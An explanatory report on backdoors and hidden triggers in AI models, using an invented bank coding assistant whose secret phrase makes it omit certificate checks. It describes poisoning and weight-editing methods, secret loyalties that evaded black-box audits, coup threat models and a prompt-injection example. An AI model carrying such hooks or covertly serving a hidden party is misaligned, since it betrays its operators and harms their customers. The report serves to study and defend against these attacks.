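# Built-in hooks and triggers in AI models that outside parties can activate

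## What a built-in hook is and who is involved

A built-in hook is any mechanism, present in an AI system before it goes into use, that lets someone other than the organisation running the system change what it does. The system behaves normally until a particular input, date or user, called the trigger, sets off different behaviour, called the payload. Some hooks are secret, and those that defeat the security the system's operator has reason to expect are called backdoors. Suppliers disclose other hooks in a contract or manual. A few hooks seem to be unintentional.

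Most of the research concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. The subject has become more pressing since companies began connecting these models to software that lets them run commands and change files, a setup engineers call an agent. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a tampered dataset or a tampered copy of a model can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code. So far this is mostly laboratory work. In the same week, Microsoft showed that small edits to a model could plant a trigger, but it had seen no attacker use the technique, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'* quotes Kevin Kirkwood, security chief at the firm Exabeam, who thinks wariness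 is justified but that the talk of "sleeper agents" "gets ahead of the evidence".

### Why a model has no lock

An ordinary program follows written rules to decide who gets access. It compares the name and password a user types with a stored record. If they match, the program allows only what that account is permitted to do, such as reading the payroll but not changing it. A programmer wrote each of these steps as lines of code, and another programmer can read them. A secret way in, such as a password that opens every account, is also written in the code, so a programmer can find it by reading, though this may take years if there are millions of lines.

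A language model consists of weights, which are stored numbers, often billions of them, and a comparatively small amount of code that does arithmetic with them. The code splits incoming text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every token that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that inside a model there is only ever the "next token". The model contains no accounts or table of permissions. A company can use the system prompt, which is text placed ahead of the user's message, to tell the model that only administrators may ask about salaries. The model will usually comply, but nothing forces it to, because the instruction is just more text feeding the same prediction.

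The software around a model, rather than the model itself, controls whether the model's output can delete a file or open a connection. In an agent, a payload doesn't have to break into the system, because the agent acts with the access its operator has already given it.

The weights get their values in two main stages. In pre-training, a developer runs the model over an enormous quantity of text and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. In fine-tuning, the same developer or somebody else trains the model further on a smaller set of examples to make it polite, good at writing code, or familiar with one company's products. Nobody writes rules at either stage, so there is no list of them to consult afterwards. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, still used statistics to identify pieces of planted triggers from the weights of small models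 he had trained on an artificial task, though this falls far short of reading a model line by line.

### A coding assistant with a secret phrase

Suppose a bank's programmers use a coding assistant. One of them asks for a function that fetches exchange rates from another company's server. The assistant writes sound code that, among other things, checks the server's certificate, a digital document that proves the server's identity. Now suppose a file in the project contains the phrase "settlement bridge, second edition" in a comment, a note for programmers that the computer ignores. This phrase is the trigger. It causes the assistant to write the same function with the certificate check switched off, which is the payload. The program still runs and passes the bank's tests, but an intruder who gets between the two servers can now read and alter the traffic.

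The bank is invented, but the weakness is real. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) describes a typical danger in which a phrase in a program's built-in documentation makes a model disable certificate checks. A comment is a good place for a trigger because it doesn't affect how the program runs. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026) points out that automated tools will filter out a trigger that changes the program's behavior.

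Researchers measure such a hook by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. If the bank's auditors knew the phrase, they could put it into 200 files and count the insecure functions that result; 190 would mean a rate of 95%. How well the model does without the trigger matters just as much to an attacker. In Khilar's worked example, a model answers questions about capital cities, and the phrase "Quartz ledger:" makes it agree with whatever wrong answer the user has suggested. A working backdoor of this kind has a success rate near 100%, while accuracy on ordinary questions stays at about 88%, so an owner who checks only ordinary questions would see no sign of it.

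The owner also can't find the trigger by trying phrases until one works. The model in most of Khilar's experiments has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, and "Quartz ledger:" takes up four of them. Four tokens make nearly six billion billion combinations, which would take about 185,000 years to test at a million a second. Microsoft, in a post announcing a scanner for backdoors, reported that fragments and misspellings of a trigger often work too, which makes the search somewhat easier. Some triggers are not phrases. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers behind the November work, gives the example of a clock passing midnight into 2027, ITPro reports, so a test in December 2026 with the correct date would not reveal the trigger.

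Some triggers make a behavior more likely rather than turning it on or off. The security company CrowdStrike gave 50 coding tasks to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, and varied a few words in the system prompt that were irrelevant to the task. According to CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the model wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases without such words. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure was 27.2%, a relative increase of a little over 40%. The figure for any one wording is rough, because each wording got only 250 answers and they were graded by another language model, which was 91% accurate on a sample checked by a person. Still, CrowdStrike found statistically significant effects for several wordings. It thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model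 to write bad code for Tibetans. It guesses that training for political conformity gave the model negative associations with certain words, and that these associations also affected the code it wrote.

### From the training data to the user

Many people have contributed to the bank's assistant before the bank's programmer opens it. In generative AI, different organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build the application, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to attacks and terminology from the American standards institute NIST.

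The chain begins with the data sources, who are all the people whose text or code ends up in the training set. Most of them don't know it is there. For a coding model, they include anyone who publishes programs on a public site. Attackers can also contribute data deliberately. Vassilev and colleagues describe datasets that consist of a list of web addresses, some of which an attacker can buy and fill with new content before anyone downloads the data.

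The next party is the supplier, the organisation that trains or distributes the model. The trainer and the distributor are often separate firms, though the bank sees only one download button. A laboratory trains the model, a third company may fine-tune it for programming and upload its own version, and a distributor such as a public model library stores copies. Anyone who can alter the stored copy can alter the model, and a stolen password may be enough to do that. A hook in a supplier's model therefore doesn't prove that the supplier put it there.

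The operator, which is the bank in the example, runs the model for its own purposes. Its control over the model depends largely on whether the weights are open or closed. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that an operator can run an open-weight model on its own hardware and modify the weights, while a closed model's weights stay with the company that made it. A bank that rents a closed model is still the operator, but it sends its programmers' files to someone else's computers and receives the output. The user is the programmer. The bank's customers are also involved because their payments pass through code the assistant wrote, though they have never heard of it.

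The last party is the key holder, who knows the trigger or can otherwise activate the hook. This may be the supplier, a former employee of the supplier, or a stranger who once contributed poisoned code. The key holder doesn't need an account at the bank, only a way to get the phrase into a file the assistant will read, such as one in a free software library that the bank's programmers download. If the trigger is a date, nobody has to deliver it. In the DeepSeek case, the operator itself sets off the effect by truthfully describing where it works.

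### Three places where a hook can sit

A "model" consists of several parts that are delivered together, and a hook can be in any of them. Microsoft distinguishes tampering with the weights from tampering with the code that comes with them.

A hook in the weights is a learned disposition to write certain code when a certain phrase appears. A virus scanner has no malicious program to find, because the hook consists only of slightly altered numbers in the model. An attacker can put it there through training data, through fine-tuning or by editing the numbers directly. Help Net Security reports that the researchers in the November experiment used direct editing, changing fewer than ten dormant neurons (small units of the network that rarely become active) without any retraining.

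A hook in the packaged files is conventional malware. An operator receives a model as a set of files, and an attacker can hide a program in them that runs as soon as somebody loads the model. In the bank's case, the assistant might write flawless code for years even though a program hidden in its files has already given an intruder access to the network. Ordinary malware scanners are the first defence because they can search the files for such a program.

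The hosting service is the last place where a hook can be added. Whoever runs the service writes the system prompt, may filter what goes in and out, and can quickly change either. *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026) studies coding assistants customised with written instructions that contain a backdoor. In one test, the trigger was any program that used Flask, a common toolkit for building websites, and the payload was a comment containing the attacker's web address. In another, the assistant had to look for security flaws, and the attacker wanted it to answer "safe". The weights can be clean in such a case, so the bank would not find the backdoor by inspecting them.

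Working out which of the three is responsible takes some care. CrowdStrike also found that DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. On DeepSeek's own app, a filter in the service could easily have caused such refusals, so CrowdStrike tested the raw open-weight model with no filter around it, and the refusals persisted. Sometimes the model planned the whole program in its reasoning and then declined in a single sentence. CrowdStrike concluded that this behaviour was in the weights.

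### Prompt injection is something else

A file can also mislead a model that has no built-in hook. In prompt injection, an attacker writes an instruction into material that the model will read and relies on the model's ordinary tendency to follow instructions. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to ignore previous instructions and approve the candidate. Microsoft, in a separate security post, describes an instruction inside an HTML comment in a report on a coding project. Browsers don't display the comment, but an AI agent reads it in the raw text.

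The two attacks look much alike to the bank, since in both some text in a file leads to bad code. In an injected comment, however, the attacker has to write what they want, for example "leave out the certificate check". Anyone who reads the raw file can see the comment's purpose, and it may work on many different models because they are built to follow instructions. The phrase "Settlement bridge, second edition" contains no instruction and has an effect only because somebody changed this particular model beforehand. If an untouched copy of the same model were given both files, the injected instruction might still succeed, but the phrase would do nothing.

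A supplier can in principle remove a planted trigger or ship a clean copy, but nobody knows how to remove a model's susceptibility to prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues compare it to the flaw behind SQL injection, an old attack in which a database executes text from a web form as a command, since in both cases data and instructions arrive mixed together. David C considers that comparison dangerous because databases have a proper fix, which guarantees that they never treat certain text as a command. A model has no inner distinction between instruction and data that would make such a fix possible, and he expects that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated. Limiting what the assistant may do helps against both attacks, because neither gives the attacker more power than the operator gave the assistant.

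The line between a planted trigger and ordinary instruction-following is not always clear. Vassilev and colleagues mention poisoned models in which a secret word switches off the model's restrictions in general, so that someone who knows the word can then ask for anything in plain language. The word is a planted trigger, but the model then follows those requests as ordinary instructions.

### A defect in whose eyes

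If a stranger slipped the phrase into the bank's assistant through poisoned code, everyone but the stranger will call it a defect. But suppose the supplier added a phrase that makes the assistant stop working if a customer does not pay, and disclosed it in the contract. The supplier would call this a feature. The bank agreed to it, but may regret that if somebody else learns the phrase, and the bank's own customers never agreed to it. Even if nobody planted or concealed anything, and the assistant merely writes worse code whenever a certain region comes up, the code is still unsafe.

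The mechanism could be nearly the same in all these cases, a condition in the weights that changes the output. The cases differ in who put the condition there, who knows about it, who can use it and what the operator had been led to expect. Which of these facts make a hook a defect, and for whom?

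## What makes a hook a backdoor

Programmers used the word "backdoor" for decades without agreeing on what it meant. In *Backdoor*, Zdziarski (2016) complains of a "know it when I see it" approach and finds the existing definitions too broad. The Oxford Dictionary's definition covers any feature or defect that allows secret, unauthorised access to data, so most security bugs would count as backdoors. The Linux Information Project's definition covers any hidden method of getting into a computer remotely, which Zdziarski thinks would include viruses and even ordinary software update services.

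An earlier paper, *Static Detection of Application Backdoors* (Wysopal and Eng, 2007), sorts backdoors into three types by where they are located. A crypto backdoor is a weakness designed into a cipher for a particular key or message. A system backdoor is a separate malicious program. An application backdoor is a change to a legitimate program that the victim would be running anyway, often made by someone with legitimate access to the source code. For example, anyone could gain remote access to Borland's Interbase database with the username "politically" and the password "correct". The backdoor went undetected for more than seven years, until the source code became public.

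The typology carries over to AI models fairly well. A malicious program packaged with the weights is a system backdoor, while a secret phrase in the weights of the bank's coding assistant most resembles an application backdoor. But a mechanism's location doesn't establish whether anyone did wrong. Wysopal and Eng describe Cart32, a shopping-cart program in which the hard-coded password "wemilo" opened undocumented functions, and ask "Backdoor or lazy developer?" without answering.

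### Two definitions

Thomas and Francillon, in *Backdoors* (2018), define a backdoor as "an intentional construct contained within a system that serves to compromise its expected security". It does this by opening up functions or information that the system would otherwise protect, and it has four components:

- The *input source* is where the activating input comes from, such as a network connection or the computer's clock.
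- The *trigger* is the condition which that input has to meet.
- The *payload* is whatever takes the program from the trigger to the state the attacker wants.
- The *privileged state* is that final state, in which the attacker can do things the system should have prevented.

Research on language models usually calls the bad behaviour itself the payload, so it merges the last two.

One of their examples is a D-Link router whose settings page normally requires a password. The router skips the password if the visitor's browser identifies itself with a string ending in "roodkcableoj28840ybtide". The input source is the network connection, the trigger is a comparison with that string, the payload is the jump past the login, and the privileged state is being logged in as a legitimate user. Read backwards, the string is "edit by 04882 joel backdoor", so it is hard to argue that the backdoor was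 an accident.

Thomas and Francillon also describe a system as a finite state machine to specify what security was "expected". A finite state machine is a diagram of every condition a program can be in and what moves it from one to the next. The same product has several such diagrams: the developer's design, the program as it runs, the program as its user imagines it, and the version an analyst reconstructs by taking it apart. A backdoor is at least partly in the developer's diagram and in the real one but is missing from the user's, whereas an administrator's ordinary login is in all of them.

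Zdziarski calls a mechanism a backdoor only if it meets three tests. It must subvert the purposes that the manufacturer disclosed to the computer's owner (intent), be active without the owner's consent (consent), and be under the control of an undisclosed actor (access). An undisclosed actor is anyone other than the owner, people the owner has authorised, and outsiders the manufacturer has told the owner about. Consent doesn't count if it is given under compulsion or if the owner can't withdraw it.

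Both definitions use the word "intent", but in different senses. Thomas and Francillon ask whether somebody put the mechanism there on purpose. Zdziarski compares what the mechanism is designed to do with what the manufacturer told the owner, which he calls the "user contract".

### Passwords, jokes and updates

Suppose a router ships with the same default password in every box and the manufacturer prints it in the manual. This is poor security, since strangers can read the manual too, but neither definition makes it a backdoor. The definitions differ slightly if the owner never opens the manual. Thomas and Francillon accept that different users expect different things, and this owner doesn't expect the password. Zdziarski asks what the manufacturer disclosed, so the printed password is not a backdoor even for this owner. His answer seems better, because otherwise a feature could become a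 backdoor just because a customer hadn't read about it.

A hidden joke also isn't a backdoor under either definition. For example, a spreadsheet program might open a small game when someone types an odd sequence of keys. This feature has an input source, a trigger and a payload, but no privileged state, because the player gains no power over the computer. It also falls outside Zdziarski's definition because no outsider controls it, even though the owner never consented to it. Similarly, a language model that answers a secret phrase with a limerick has a hook but no backdoor, though its operator may reasonably wonder whether the supplier left in other hidden behaviors.

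An automatic update channel gives its manufacturer far more power than most backdoors would, because it can replace the software on the machine. It still doesn't count as a backdoor, since the owner knows about it and has switched it on. If a government secretly orders the manufacturer to send spyware through the channel, Zdziarski says the channel has become a backdoor, because an undisclosed actor controls it and uses it against its stated purpose. The channel's code hasn't changed, however, and Thomas and Francillon's diagrams show only which steps a program can take, not who is behind them, so the channel looks the same before and after the order. On their definition, any backdoor would be in the spyware. If criminals break into the channel instead, Zdziarski calls it compromised rather than a backdoor, because the manufacturer's intentions haven't changed.

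Zdziarski's access test depends on control. The computer worm Code Red II passes because it let an attacker control the infected machine, while the worm My Doom fails because it was built to flood one company's website with traffic and accepted no further commands. This makes hooks triggered by a date hard to classify. If the bank's assistant starts writing insecure code at midnight on 1 January 2027 and its maker never contacts it again, it looks more like My Doom. Arguably, though, the maker controls the bank's systems indirectly by exploiting the insecure code, and Zdziarski accepts some indirect control. Thomas and Francillon avoid this problem because they expressly allow the system clock as an input source.

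### The forgotten account

The definitions differ more seriously on test code left in by accident. Suppose a programmer adds a "test" account to try out a login page, forgets about it, and the company ships the product. Thomas and Francillon would call this an intentional backdoor, because the program compares a name with a fixed string and lets the visitor in, and they treat any such explicit step from trigger to payload as deliberate. They know that manufacturers often describe backdoors as leftover debugging functions. All eleven real products they examined contained such explicit steps, and they conclude that those responsible should be held accountable.

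The account easily meets Zdziarski's consent test and also his access test, since anyone who discovers it can use it, but it may not meet his intent test. His closest example is File Relay, a service that Apple ran on millions of iPhones without telling their owners. It let a previously paired computer copy data from the phone, bypassing the owner's backup encryption. Apple said the service was for diagnostics. Zdziarski thinks it could count as a backdoor if Apple meant to bypass the encryption, even if only for internal use. He calls it "just a bad day of engineering" if the bypass was a side effect.

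Thomas and Francillon judge the case by the form of the code, while Zdziarski judges it by the maker's purpose. Thomas and Francillon's rule is hard on a careless programmer who meant to create the account but not to leave it in the finished product. But an outsider can apply the rule without knowing anyone's intentions, and it removes the excuse a dishonest manufacturer would try first.

### A bug planted on purpose

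That advantage disappears when the attacker avoids explicit steps. In 2003 someone added a few lines to a copy of the source code of the Linux operating system, including the expression "current->uid = 0". This made the user the administrator, whose number is 0, if a program called the function with an unusual pair of options. The line looked like a check on whether the user was already the administrator, because the programming language C uses two equals signs to compare values and one to change them.

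Wysopal and Eng compare this with a flaw found in 2006 in X.Org, the software that draws windows on many Linux machines. Because of a missing pair of brackets, a check that should have reserved certain options for the administrator let everyone through. They think it was probably a mistake but see "no way to be certain". They also describe how someone can deliberately write an exploitable bug that looks correct enough to get past a reviewer, and note that this gives the author "plausible deniability".

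Thomas and Francillon address this problem by defining two categories besides the intentional backdoor. A *deniable backdoor* looks like a bug, but the circumstances suggest it was intentional. An *accidental vulnerability* is a bug without any evidence of intent. The code may be identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires other evidence. A log of changes can show who added a line and when, as with the Linux attempt. Without a log, an analyst can compare two versions of a program and ask whether there was a good reason for the change. Code that does nothing except help someone gain privileges is also suspicious. Thomas and Francillon admit that all this depends on human intuition and isn't proof.

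Their definition depends on what the author intended, but their classification depends on what others can show, so a sufficiently careful attacker's real backdoor will be classified as an accident. Zdziarski doesn't resolve this mismatch either. He allows that a manufacturer might leave a hole open on purpose but says that this is difficult to demonstrate.

Attackers sometimes reveal their intent by making a flaw apply only in selected cases. Thomas and Francillon sketch a program that sends the username "bugdoor" to a faulty password check and every other username to a sound one. The faulty check alone could pass for a mistake, but a programmer has no innocent reason to use it for only one username.

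### Authorisation without a login

A language model has no privileged state in the ordinary sense. The bank's assistant was always allowed to write code, including bad code. When the secret phrase makes it leave out the certificate check, nobody logs in and no access rights change. On a strict reading of Thomas and Francillon's definition, the fourth component is missing, so the hook is not a backdoor.

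They offer a way around this because they count abuse of a privilege as a privileged state, alongside gaining new privileges and getting in without authentication. The assistant has the bank's permission to write the bank's code, and the phrase lets a stranger exploit that permission. An understanding about who may steer the model, and for what purpose, takes the place of a login. The supplier steers it through training, the operator through the system prompt, and the user through requests. Text that lets anyone else steer the model has roughly the same effect as a stolen password in an ordinary program.

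*Loyal Agents* (2026), on training agents to protect the people they act for, points out that the model itself must judge whose interests it represents and who has authority to see what. This judgment is much vaguer than a table of passwords, and the model can get it wrong without any hook. If a bank's agent reveals the bank's negotiating limit because the other side asked politely, the bank has suffered a breach, but nobody planted anything. A mistake about authority therefore isn't enough to show a backdoor. Something built into the model must give the outsider this influence.

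### Whose consent

Zdziarski's criterion is the consent of the computer's owner, by which he means whoever is entitled to control access to it. If the bank runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the owner is the bank. If the bank rents a closed model, the machines belong to the supplier, but it makes more sense to require the bank's consent there too, because the bank decides which employees may use the assistant and which files the assistant can read. If owning the hardware were what counted, the supplier would be consenting to its own hook, and no hook it put in a hosted model could be a backdoor.

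This gets more complicated when the user of a device isn't its owner. Zdziarski switches from the owner's viewpoint to the user's when he discusses the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the National Security Agency endorsed and that gave the American government a built-in way to decrypt messages. AT&T put the chip in a telephone security device, the TSD-3600, and Zdziarski considers a government employee who has been handed one. The manual didn't mention surveillance, so the device passes all three of his tests for a backdoor. News reports had revealed what the chip could do, but he doesn't count those as disclosure by the manufacturer.

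The same mechanism can therefore be a backdoor to one person and a known feature to another. Suppose the bank secretly instructs its customer chatbot to recommend the bank's own investment funds. The misled customers have a complaint against the bank, but the bank's security is intact. "Backdoor" is still best defined from the operator's point of view, because the operator grants the permissions that a payload abuses and can withdraw them or refuse the product.

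An easier case is a phrase, disclosed by the supplier, that stops the assistant if the bank doesn't pay. The bank can't remove the phrase, so on Zdziarski's strict view it may not have properly consented. But the supplier has disclosed the phrase's purpose and who controls it, so the phrase doesn't meet the other two tests and isn't a backdoor. If a blackmailer learns the phrase, Zdziarski would presumably call the mechanism compromised. The phrase could still be a vulnerability, since that depends on whether somebody can exploit it, not on why it's there.

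### When millions of people wrote the training data

Most people whose text ends up in a training set have no plans for the model, but one of them might. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. They say the text let users get around the model's restrictions. If so, one contributor had a purpose for the text that the model's supplier did not share.

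Thomas and Francillon's definition can cover this case. It requires somebody to have inserted the construct deliberately, and they mention device makers who unknowingly ship backdoors in other companies' software. Zdziarski's test fits less well because it depends on the manufacturer's intentions. By the reasoning he applies to a hijacked update service, a poisoned model would be merely compromised. That is hard to accept when the model was already poisoned when the bank received it and never had a clean version that someone could later compromise.

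A hook's purpose is harder to prove. Thomas and Francillon's shortcut is to look for an explicit step from trigger to payload, but this doesn't work on a model's weights, which contain no line of code that compares text with a secret phrase. Judged by form alone, every hook in the weights looks like a deniable one. Banerjee and Aarne warn that poisoned examples may leave "no obvious fingerprints in the final system". They imagine a coding agent in 2028 that writes subtle bugs into American software, rarely enough that its bug rate stays within the normal range for AI-written code.

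The trigger can still give the attacker away, as the username "bugdoor" does. If an arbitrary phrase reliably makes the bank's assistant drop certificate checks, there are few innocent explanations. A natural trigger is much easier to deny. For example, mentioning Tibet worsened DeepSeek-R1's code, and CrowdStrike doubted that anyone had intended the effect. Banerjee and Aarne's scenario also uses a natural trigger, the comment conventions and naming styles typical of American programmers. They remark, however, that such a trigger might activate too often and be exposed by the developer's own tests, so the attacker might prefer a passphrase or require two triggers at once.

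Intent is still a sensible requirement for calling something a backdoor, as long as it can be anyone's intent, because the word is an accusation and there must be someone to accuse. An operator deciding whether to keep using a model shouldn't wait for proof of intent.

Because "backdoor" implies an accusation, some researchers also dislike the phrase "positive backdoor", which others use for secret triggers with a protective purpose. Li and Kim (2026), in *Position*, want to replace it with "Secret Alignment". They mainly worry about overclaiming and would presume that such protections are insecure until rigorous tests show otherwise. The two software definitions give another reason to drop the phrase, since a trigger that an operator plants in its own model to expose thieves isn't hidden from the operator and doesn't defeat the operator's security.

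### From a fixed trigger to a hidden loyalty

Every hook so far pairs a condition with a response. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe a more ambitious kind in *AI-Enabled Coups*, their study of how a small group could use very advanced AI to seize control of a state. In one route, an AI system seems to serve an institution but secretly works for somebody else, like a human spy. They call this a secret loyalty. This report uses the term hidden loyalty, meaning a trained disposition to advance a particular party's interests in secret, without a fixed trigger or payload.

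Davidson and colleagues contrast an instilled loyalty with a planted trigger, which gives a model "a few pre-selected abnormal behaviors". A loyal system would pursue its controller's interests flexibly, even in situations the controller never thought of. They also distinguish this loyalty from deception that emerges in training by itself, because someone instils the loyalty on purpose. They think an executive at a leading AI company is the most likely beneficiary, but a government official, a senior employee or a foreign adversary could also be behind it. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) considers an attacker who instils the loyalty through poisoned training data.

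Hooks range continuously from a fixed trigger to a full loyalty. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes this range with two scales, one for how many circumstances activate the hook and one for how freely the model chooses its actions. The bank's assistant is at the narrow end of both, since one phrase makes it omit one check. If any program that handles foreign payments activated the hook instead of the phrase, the activation would be broader but the response would still be fixed. If the phrase were still required but the response could vary, the assistant would help the stranger in whatever way suited the occasion. At the far end of both scales, the assistant needs no phrase and constantly looks for opportunities to help the stranger.

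*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes the most demanding case, in which the attacker specifies a goal instead of a behaviour and leaves the model to work out how to pursue it. The model must represent who the favoured party is and what that party wants, recognise a chance to help, weigh the risk of discovery and choose an action. Banerjee and Aarne think that current models lack the awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme in this way, though they expect this could change soon.

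Lamerton and Roger (2026) describe an intermediate case in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open-weight model, to favour one politician. The model was meant to encourage users to act, even violently, when they expressed extreme views that would benefit this politician if acted on, and to behave normally otherwise. It gave this encouragement in about 70% of conversations that met the condition, at most 2.5% of similar conversations that did not, and at most 1% of conversations where a different politician stood to gain. Audits that could only question the model mostly missed the loyalty.

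The loyalty was harder to install than a plain trigger. Lamerton and Roger's training set for it had 60,237 conversations, many of them counterexamples in which the model was supposed to refuse. A fixed trigger trained under matched conditions worked almost every time after fewer than 1,000 examples. A version of the loyalty trained without the counterexamples gave the encouragement for the wrong politician in 19% of cases, mostly for politicians of a similar kind. It had apparently learned loyalty to a category of people, so an attacker who wants a model to serve only one member of that category has to train it specifically to do so.

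A full loyalty fits neither software definition neatly. Thomas and Francillon say every backdoor has a trigger, and the only possible trigger here is the model's own judgement that the moment is right. Zdziarski's definition doesn't require a trigger, but it does require someone in control. A model that works for its hidden beneficiary without receiving orders resembles My Doom, which he excludes. A loyalty that activates on a password or takes instructions from its beneficiary would meet his definition.

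### Values that a supplier publishes

Training makes every model favour some outcomes over others, and several suppliers publish what they are aiming for, usually in a model spec, a document that describes how the supplier intends the model to behave. If the spec puts the supplier's safety rules above the operator's instructions, the operator gives up some control, but it can read the rule, test the model against it and buy a different model. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mainly contrasts open loyalties, which governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with, with secret ones, which are designed to escape them.

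A hidden loyalty is objectionable because the operator wrongly believes the model works for the operator. Loyalty itself isn't objectionable, and *Loyal Agents* tries to increase it by producing agents that complete a task for their principal without revealing information the other side could exploit.

Disclosing a loyalty doesn't make it safe. In one scenario that worries Davidson and colleagues, a government buys military robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody has said clearly which comes first. Zdziarski takes a similar view of governments that openly take over an update service. He doesn't call this a backdoor, because it is disclosed, but he considers it "much worse than a backdoor".

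A model can favour someone without anyone disclosing or intending it. In July 2025, Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, turned out to consult Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a secret loyalty as something a person has intentionally caused, so if xAI is right, Grok didn't have one. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* doesn't require intention, only that the model's outputs advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure. Grok might qualify under this definition, if repeating Musk's opinions counts as advancing his interests. Under either definition, a company that had used Grok to give its customers neutral answers would have had the same problem.

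## How hooks enter a model

An attacker can put a hook into a model by training it on chosen examples or by overwriting its weights directly. Training, the older method, works because a model can learn two opposite behaviors without either interfering with the other.

### Two lessons in one model

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how far the model's answers are from the answers in the training examples. Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, express the attacker's aim as a sum of two losses. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker wants the weights θ that minimise

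average of L(f(x; θ), y) over clean examples + average of L(f(x*; θ), b) over triggered examples

Here L is the loss, f(x; θ) is the model's answer to an input x, y is the correct answer, x* is an input containing the trigger, and b is the answer the attacker wants. The attacker doesn't have to run the training, because a supplier who unknowingly trains on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples minimises a weighted version of this sum.

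The same request has a secure answer in one term and an insecure answer in the other, but the terms conflict only if the model ignores the trigger. Suppose the bank's coding assistant must either include the certificate check or leave it out, and the loss is the usual one, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer in the example. A model that ignores the secret phrase can do no better than give each answer 50%, for a loss of 0.69 on each term and 1.39 in total. A model that uses the phrase can give the example's answer nearly 100% both times, which brings the total loss almost to zero. Training therefore teaches the model to use the phrase. Since the clean examples don't contain the phrase, the model can learn this without getting worse at them.

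*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) demonstrated this with image classifiers. The paper describes a hypothetical pair of networks, in which one classifies images normally, the other detects the trigger, and a final step lets the second override the first. An attacker usually can't add a second network because the customer has specified the design, so the experiment tested whether one ordinary network could be trained to do both jobs.

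Gu and colleagues planted hooks in a network that read handwritten digits by altering its training data. The standard network was 99.5% accurate. They added copies of some training images with a small bright mark in the corner and a false label, and trained 90 versions, one for each combination of true digit and false label. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at least 99.91% of marked images received the false label. They also found filters in the first layer of some of these networks that responded specifically to the mark.

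They then built a hook into a network that classified American traffic signs, using a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The network classified 90.3% of stop signs bearing the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network without the hook, so a customer who tested it on clean images would have had little reason to reject it. When the researchers stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

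### Text from the open web

The attacker in *BadNets* ran the whole training process. Someone who poisons pre-training data needs much less access, because they only have to publish text that a supplier will later collect. A 2023 study by Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used training dataset.

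Researchers used to express the amount of text an attacker had to plant as a percentage of the training data, for example 0.1%. That made large models look fairly safe, because they train on so much text. By a common rule of thumb, a model with 13 billion weights needs about 260 billion tokens, so 0.1% is 260 million, far more than most attackers could slip in unnoticed.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the percentage of training data that is poisoned hardly matters. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as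 much clean text as the smallest.

The 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total. They made up 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-weight model, and 0.0035% of the roughly 12 billion used to train the smallest model. If the attack's success had depended on this percentage, the attack on the larger model would have required about 5,400 poisoned documents to reach 0.0035%.

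Larger models learn from fewer examples, and Souly and colleagues think this may offset the dilution. They also suspect that an attack's success depends on how many training steps include poisoned examples. In a smaller experiment they resumed the training of an existing model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The absolute number of poisoned examples again mattered most, although attacks needed more of them when many were crowded into the same step.

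The result doesn't show that 250 documents would give a stranger control of a leading model. Gibberish is a simple payload, which the researchers chose partly because they could measure it during pre-training. A payload such as subtly insecure code might need more examples. The largest model they tested is also much smaller than DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. They didn't test whether the hook survives the further training that turns a raw model into a product, but *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) cites newer evidence on this from Hu and colleagues, also from 2026. In that work, poisoned pre-training data gave agents a hidden tendency to run an attacker's commands, and the tendency survived later clean training.

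The supplier is in the best position to notice, since it holds the data and the bank normally never sees it. But 250 documents are easy to miss in data equivalent to roughly 155 million documents of the same length. A filter might catch pages that end in gibberish, but it would have more trouble with working programs that omit a security check. Souly and colleagues also mention research in which a model learned a response to a prompt although neither appeared in the training text, so even a perfect search for the trigger could find nothing.

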